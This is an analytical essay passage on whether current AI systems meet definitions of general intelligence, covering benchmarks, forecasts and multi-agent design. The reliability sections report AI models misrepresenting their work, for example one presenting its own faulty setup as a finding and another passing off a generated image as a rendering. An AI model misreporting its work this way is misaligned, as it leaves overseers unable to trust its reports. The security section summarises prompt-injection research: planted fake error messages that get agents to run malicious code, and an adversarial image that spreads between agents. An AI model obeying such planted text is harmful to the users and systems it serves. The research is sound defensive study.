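In finance, a general model soon outperformed a specialist one. In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters and about half of its training text from financial sources. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of linked questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. The result shows that a specialist can fall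 behind a general model trained with far more computing power, as GPT-4 was. It doesn't show that general text is better than financial text for a model of a given size. On the narrow task of picking out names in financial agreements, a small program trained only for that task still beat GPT-4.

Mathematics shifted from specialised systems towards general models within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, finishing one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each reached the gold-medal score by solving five problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Specialised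 software is still useful in mathematics for checking proofs, a task that requires no breadth.

In the 2026 planning comparison described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best planning program but needed far more computing power.

Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein shapes and in driving. AlphaFold works out the positions of thousands of atoms from a protein's sequence. A general language model can run AlphaFold and interpret the result, but can't predict the shape as accurately on its own. Driverless taxis run on systems built for driving, which must combine several streams of sensor data and react within a fraction of a second.

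Unlike finance and mathematics, these fields have inputs and outputs that aren't text, and a great deal of specialised data with a clear measure of success. In driving, a slow answer is also useless. General models are weakest where their main advantage, what they have learned from text, helps least. But this can change. In 2024 researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Gemini. It planned routes through traffic well, but it could take in only a few camera frames at a time, couldn't use laser or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power.

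### Why learning many tasks can help with each

The Waymo researchers also found that training EMMA simultaneously on planning, spotting objects and mapping the road improved its performance on all three. Researchers call this positive transfer, and it is the main reason to expect one general model to beat a set of separate ones.

In a simple statistical model, the avoidable error is roughly proportional to the number of quantities the model has to learn divided by the number of examples. Suppose there are 20 tasks with 1,000 examples each, and every task depends on 100 quantities, 90 of which are the same for all the tasks.

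- A separate model for each task has to learn 100 quantities from 1,000 examples, which gives an error of 0.10.
- A joint model has to learn 90 shared quantities and ten for each task, or 290 in all, from 20,000 examples. Its error is 0.0145, about a seventh as large.

If the tasks had nothing in common, the joint model would have 2,000 quantities to learn and no advantage. Liao and colleagues come close to assuming this when they treat specialists' knowledge as almost entirely separate. But translation, law and programming seem to overlap, since they all require understanding a request, following an argument and noticing contradictions.

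Transfer also requires a large enough model. In 2023 a group of robotics laboratories pooled their data in the Open X-Embodiment project. A small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods where they had little data. But where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did worse than one trained on that laboratory's robot alone, because it was too small to learn everything. A much larger model trained on the pool beat both.

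Many general models use the mixture-of-experts design described earlier, and Liao and colleagues cite its success as support for specialists. But a mixture of experts is a single model. Its developers train the experts and the router together on the same data, and the experts share the rest of the network, so they benefit from transfer. The experts also don't necessarily specialise in anything a person would recognise. When the French company Mistral studied its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between the subject of a text and the experts that processed it. The design's success supports activating only part of a model for each token, but it isn't evidence that separately built systems work well together.

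### When a small specialist is worth building

A small specialised model can be preferable to a more capable general one if it does the task well enough and is much cheaper to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small specialised models could handle 40% to 70% of the language model calls in three open-source agents, but they didn't test this by replacing the calls.

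Suppose a general model processes an insurance form for 2 cents and a specialist does it for 0.1 cents. If the specialist costs $19,000 to build and maintain, it pays for itself after

$19,000 ÷ $0.019 = 1 million forms

An insurer may well have that many forms, but few firms need to value a million vineyards. If the general model's price then falls to 0.2 cents, the break-even point rises to 19 million forms. Falling prices for general models therefore weaken the financial case for specialists, even those that work well.

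A firm can also give every form to the specialist first and send only the doubtful ones to the general model. If one form in ten is sent on, the average cost per form is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 cents, which is 85% less than using the general model alone. This is safe only if the specialist can tell which forms are doubtful, and a system trained on one kind of work may not recognise a form that falls outside it.

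This makes specialised systems attractive for frequent, predictable tasks, where developers can also collect examples and measure errors. It is not a reason to build them for the rare and unforeseen tasks that a definition of general intelligence has to cover.

### How errors travel between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can grow or shrink. Liao and colleagues describe each connection between agents by how much it magnifies an error. Over five connections in a row, an error grows to about 2.5 times its original size if each connection makes it 20% larger, and shrinks to about a third if each makes it 20% smaller. They recommend putting checks after long chains and before important decisions to reduce errors at those points.

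Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams left out needed context at a rate of 8%, against 16% to 25% for the baseline, because the orchestrator compared what the agents sent back. Agents in hybrid teams had more complicated rules for communicating and misunderstood one another more often. They failed to coordinate at a rate of 12%, against 2% for centralised teams.

In the same study, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Those figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the records and reflect extra work caused by poor coordination rather than how often teams fail.

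*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from teams of agents that forecast events. In one, an agent with the right view gave it up after the others criticised it. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking what it was based on. Testing each agent separately could easily miss both problems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can come from the way parts interact even when every part works as designed, so somebody has to check the whole system too.

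### More connections, more openings

Attackers can use the same connections. Five agents that can all write to one another have 20 one-way channels, while an orchestrator with four agents has eight. If each channel independently has a 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is 82% in the first system and 92% in the second.

Agents may also follow instructions from one another that they would reject from an outside source. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted instructions in files and web pages and disguised them as error messages. An agent that read such a file reported the "error" to the orchestrator, which treated the report as genuine and told a coding agent to run the supposed fix. The attack could succeed even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection, because the coding agent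 received the instruction from the orchestrator, which it trusted.

A planted instruction can also copy itself. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and kept images in memory. They gave one agent an image designed to make models misbehave and pass it on to other agents. It reached almost all the agents in about 30 rounds. Even if the number of affected agents had doubled every round, reaching a million would have taken 20 rounds. The agents were all copies of one 2023 model, which is the easiest case for an attacker. A mix of models would probably have slowed the image's spread.

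Dividing the work can also make a system safer, as long as the agents have different permissions. In the CaMeL design described earlier, for example, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. A firm could similarly let one agent read incoming invoices and another make payments, with ordinary software between them that passes on only an amount and an approved account number. A fraudster who deceives the first agent could still get a false invoice paid to a real supplier, but couldn't have the money sent to an unapproved account. A single agent with both permissions would need some other safeguard.

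## Do today's systems meet the definition, and what do forecasts of it say?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within about a week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out on 10 September that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

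The society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It had to use evidence about earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which tests whether a machine can originate something its designers can't account for. The scores OpenAI had published for Astra were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work in many fields, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers command-line work.

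Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They bet at odds of 10 to 1 in Marcus's favour, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The tasks are to follow a new film, follow a new novel, write biographies without invented facts, pick up an unfamiliar video game within hours, draft legal briefs without invented cases, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn written proofs into a form a computer can check.

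To pass eight of the ten tasks, a system has to do at least one of the three prize-winning ones. Hardly anyone could do that, and several readers of the announcement complained that the list tests for superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that the bet is too lenient in a different way, because it doesn't require repeatability, and one legal brief without an invented case might be a fluke. Another suggested that a specialised system like AlphaFold might manage the scientific discovery, which would make the bet a test of AI as a whole and not of any one system.

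### Did generality come years earlier?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the announcements were late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). The first large language models were barely articulate but general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model trained on this one task will attempt an open-ended set of others. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains the broader capacity.

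This is a good argument about range, but it doesn't answer the reply from Morris and colleagues that breadth isn't enough without reliable performance.

Two founders of the field disagree with Agüera y Arcas in the same article. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. That objection is about how a system learns, so it doesn't count against a claim about which tasks the system can do. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first of these points is close to a concession to Agüera y Arcas if the standard is what skilled adults can do.

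Others found the claim early but not absurd. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Shane Legg told the Financial Times it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. The DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In its launch essay, the institute concedes that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expects those gaps to close soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

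### Range

Nobody has tested today's systems on most of the tasks the definition covers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks against a standard list of 923 American occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions, and the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total. Coverage was 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has a commercial interest in new benchmarks. It also left out benchmarks that models have already saturated, so the true coverage is higher. Even so, a claim that some system can do "most economically valuable work" is largely an extrapolation from computing and office jobs.

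Today's systems can do a very wide range of the tasks they have been tested on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 settled two open questions about black holes, created three working electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The last of these looks a lot like the tenth task in Marcus's bet.

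The safeguards described in the Anthropic announcement also make the word "any" harder to apply. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations get Mythos. If a tester counts refusals as failures, Fable has a narrower range than Mythos. It seems fairer to judge the capability on Mythos and the product on Fable, and to specify which of the two a claim is about.

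### The standard, tested at one employer

Around the beginning of 2026, GPT-5.2 matched skilled professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's well-known test of realistic tasks from dozens of occupations, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. In this test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that the effect on the economy nevertheless remained small, and concludes that even a costly, carefully made benchmark like this one is a poor guide to automation.

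Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his job to AI. It failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt in October. Six models tried 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Epoch graded each result against a rubric of what it would expect from a member of staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

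Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

Models did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on jobs that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

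Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just set the index's record of 174. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

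A model can average 82% on rubric items and still rarely pass a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 items and the model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently. It will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting them all, it would need a probability of about 96.6% per item. Real rubric items aren't independent, since a result that meets one tends to meet others, but the arithmetic shows why the average score can rise while the pass rate stays at zero.

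The headline result, "none on any task", also needs some care. Before the October test, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail. Epoch also wrote and applied the standard itself, and it is a demanding employer in one narrow line of work. The test does show that models near the top of almost every benchmark still need someone to check and repair their work on ordinary assignments at a research organisation, which is a serious problem for a claim that they can do arbitrary tasks.

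### The standard, tested on paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for money, in fields such as architecture, 3D design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good, by the standard of a paying client. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results:

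| Model | Projects automated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's launch | 6 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%. Part of the rise came from better conditions. Each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Fable 5 is two releases older than Fable 5.2, so the best rate has probably risen again.

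A model can match experts on GDPval while its successors satisfy a freelancer's client less than one time in six because the tasks differ a great deal. Most GDPval tasks come with the necessary files and end in documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suits a language model. Freelance projects often require someone to operate a 3D modelling or video program and then look critically at the result. The center gives the example of a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then delivered an attractive picture made by an image generator instead of one rendered from that model.

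Judging such work is also hard for AI. The center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched that of human evaluators. On the newer models, its pass rates were far too high, at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from people. It still ranked the models almost correctly. Claims about paid work that depend on an AI judge should therefore be discounted heavily, unless they are only about which model is better.

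The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks that deliberately ignores each industry's contribution to GDP and concentrates on fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra leads this benchmark despite poor results in software engineering, but at Epoch it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split in September's models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but its 164 for software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

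Research is a harder standard still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had published after the models' training. At best, the models achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one technique, which was good enough to publish, and many human researchers would fail to match it in the same time. The result is still relevant to anyone who expects AI to take over AI research, because that work consists of finding such techniques.

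### Reliability

The scores above are averages over tasks and don't show how often a model would succeed if given the same job again, so pass^k remains unknown. But they provide evidence about whether a system warns its user when it has failed, which the reliability clause also requires.

The evidence suggests that unflagged failures are common, at least on open-ended work. Astra presented its own faulty setup as a discovery, and GPT-5.5 passed off a generated picture as a rendering. The center found that agents on freelance projects usually overrated their own work, which is why it added a critic. Owen and Bye subtitled their findings on AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Models also differ widely in how readily they guess at facts they lack. Unflagged failures would have to stay below 1 in 20 to meet even the loosest limit in the clause proposed earlier. If Epoch would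 reject every result and the model presents them all as finished, the rate of unflagged failure on those tasks is close to 100%.

### Long tasks

Current systems look best on long software tasks, with 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks that a program can check. But in figures from OpenAI's own staff, agents finished without help only 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for a model. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the freelance projects but couldn't, because success rates didn't fall as the human time rose and, if anything, increased slightly. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons measured only on programming therefore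 can't establish whether a system meets a definition that covers all remote work.

### Security

Recent models resist planted instructions far better than those of early 2026, but attacks still succeed against them a few per cent of the time in some settings. Attackers have also improved. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without help for about $1,000 each. It identified flaws to attack by studying security patches that hadn't yet reached users. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best downloadable models are about six or seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

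A firm's system may therefore face much more capable attackers in the autumn than it did in March, so a single demonstration is less likely to settle this clause than any of the others.

### What is still missing

Every test in this section is done on a computer, so physical work is largely untested. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which is on the AGI Society's list, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee with whatever machine is there. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for Fable 5.2, but that doesn't show it could pass the coffee test. Physical ability doesn't matter for definitions that cover only cognitive tasks, but current systems don't meet a definition that covers every occupation.

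The other gap is lasting learning on the job, which even the cognitive definitions tend to require. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can keep notes, which work well for facts, such as a client's preference for step-free venues, but less well for skills that are hard to write down. A new designer at Epoch would absorb the house style over a few weeks of corrections, but Fable 5.1 missed it despite having plenty of examples. None of the tests described here measures whether a system is better at a job in its second month than in its first.

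Whether today's systems qualify as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition. They satisfy a definition that requires only breadth, as Agüera y Arcas says, and they may be close to doing most of what typical people can do at a computer. They don't match skilled adults on most remote work, and nothing suggests that they could meet the full reliability requirement outside a few fields where a computer can check the results.

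### The survey with two answers

Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, rather than every task, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

The 69-year gap is very odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, there should be no occupation left that they can't do. The two questions went to different respondents, chosen at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain it. There are several other possible reasons:

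- The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and respondents also had to think of a job likely to be among the last to go. "Every task" calls up no such difficult example.
- A job includes things that nobody lists as a task, such as noticing a colleague's mistake or taking the blame. It also lasts for years. Someone who imagines a machine doing a task once may be much less willing to trust it with the job.
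- The survey asked about feasibility, not adoption, but people who picture a whole profession disappearing may also think of laws, unions and customers who want a human being.

The gap was much smaller for early dates. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they would automate every occupation by 2037. Most of the disagreement is about how long the last and hardest part will take, which is where reliability matters most. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it predates nearly all the evidence in this section. It is best read as a warning that a single date means little without the question that was asked.

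### What Metaculus asks for

The forecasting site Metaculus has had two main questions about AGI. In the easier one, forecasters predict when a "weakly general" system will do four things: reliably pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

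For the harder forecasting question, a system has to answer the subject questions and solve the programming problems described earlier, pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Both forecasting questions require a single unified system to do all of their tasks.

Very little of this tests reliability. The easier question uses the word "reliably" about its Turing test but gives no figure. In the harder question, the programming problems come closest to testing reliability, because only the first attempt at each counts. The requirement of 75% in every subject protects against a hidden weak area, but a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would meet it. The robot would need to finish only one car, even after many failures. Neither question requires a system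 to do the same thing ten times in a row, so both could resolve "yes" years before any system met a serious reliability requirement.

In 2020, the median forecast for the harder question was about 50 years away. By December 2024 it was 2031, and the median for the easier question was several years earlier. These forecasts predate every model discussed in this section, and they mainly show how far opinion can shift while the wording of the question stays the same.

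### Forecasts by people who run laboratories

In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% and called the estimate provisional, according to the news site Digg. Legg had earlier put the chance at 50%. The definition covers the cognitive things that people can typically do. The new estimate is consistent with Legg's statement in September that it was premature to say AGI had arrived, because few gaps remain under Legg's definition and much can change in a year at the current pace.

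Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that his estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

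Passing the Einstein Test would be excellent evidence of originality, since the developers can't have supplied the answer, and the world's writing up to 1911 is a small training set by modern standards. But it is an odd test of general competence, because it has only one task, a single success would be enough, and nearly every physicist who ever lived would fail. A system could pass it and still be very bad at routine tasks such as booking a conference hall.

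Kanchwala also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would come within two to three years. That is a demanding standard with an early date. The three forecasts cluster around the same few years, but they predict different things, so they don't support a single conclusion. All three come from people whose companies are building the systems they forecast.

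The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, handles the problem better by forecasting separate milestones. One is an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and another is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the original scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates more than once. Separate milestones let readers see whether a revision concerns coding, research or everything else.

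### How a reliability requirement moves a date

Someone who extrapolates from time horizons has to choose a success rate, usually 50%, and the choice matters more than the length of the task. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the waiting time is

waiting time = D × (log₂(L ÷ h) + log₂(1 ÷ r))

- D is the doubling time.
- L is the length of task the forecaster cares about.
- h is the current 50% horizon.
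- r is the horizon at the required success rate, as a share of the 50% horizon.

For a task of one working month (167 hours) and a current horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, the first term is log₂(167 ÷ 27), or about 2.6 doublings. If the required success rate is 50%, r is 1 and the second term is zero. If the required rate is 99%, Ord's assumption of a constant hazard rate makes r about 1/69, and the second term adds 6.1 doublings. On the flatter curve that fits Claude Opus 4.6, the second term adds more than 12 doublings.

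| Required success rate | Constant hazard, doubling every 3.6 months | Opus 4.6's curve, doubling every 3.6 months | Constant hazard, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80% | March 2028 | October 2028 | May 2029 |
| 99% | July 2029 | June 2031 | December 2031 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% therefore delays the date by almost two years at best, and by nearly four in the other two columns. At the faster pace, tripling the task length would delay it by less than six months. Two people who agree on the data and the trends can still differ by nearly four years if one has in mind a system that usually succeeds and the other has in mind one that can work unsupervised.

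These dates are illustrations, not predictions, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon, the trend could speed up or stall, and the underlying tasks are mostly software. But the same thing happens with the freelance projects, where time horizons don't apply. A common way to extrapolate a percentage is to assume that its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rise at a steady rate. They rose by about 2.0 between 2.5% and 15.8%. They would have to rise another 1.7 to get from 15.8% to 50%, and 6.3 to get from 15.8% to 99%, so the wait for 99% would be almost four times as long as the wait for 50%. This ratio is more believable than any date, since the trend is based on only two points.

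### When a contract depended on the word

For some years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were set to change once OpenAI reached AGI, and the two companies reportedly used $100 billion in profit as the threshold. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, but revenue sharing would still end once the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached.

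The expert panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but the experts would still have needed a definition. In April 2026 the companies removed most of what depended on that decision by setting fixed dates instead. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves, and Microsoft's non-exclusive licence lasts until 2032. When Brockman said five months later that "we're there", the remark had no effect on those payments.
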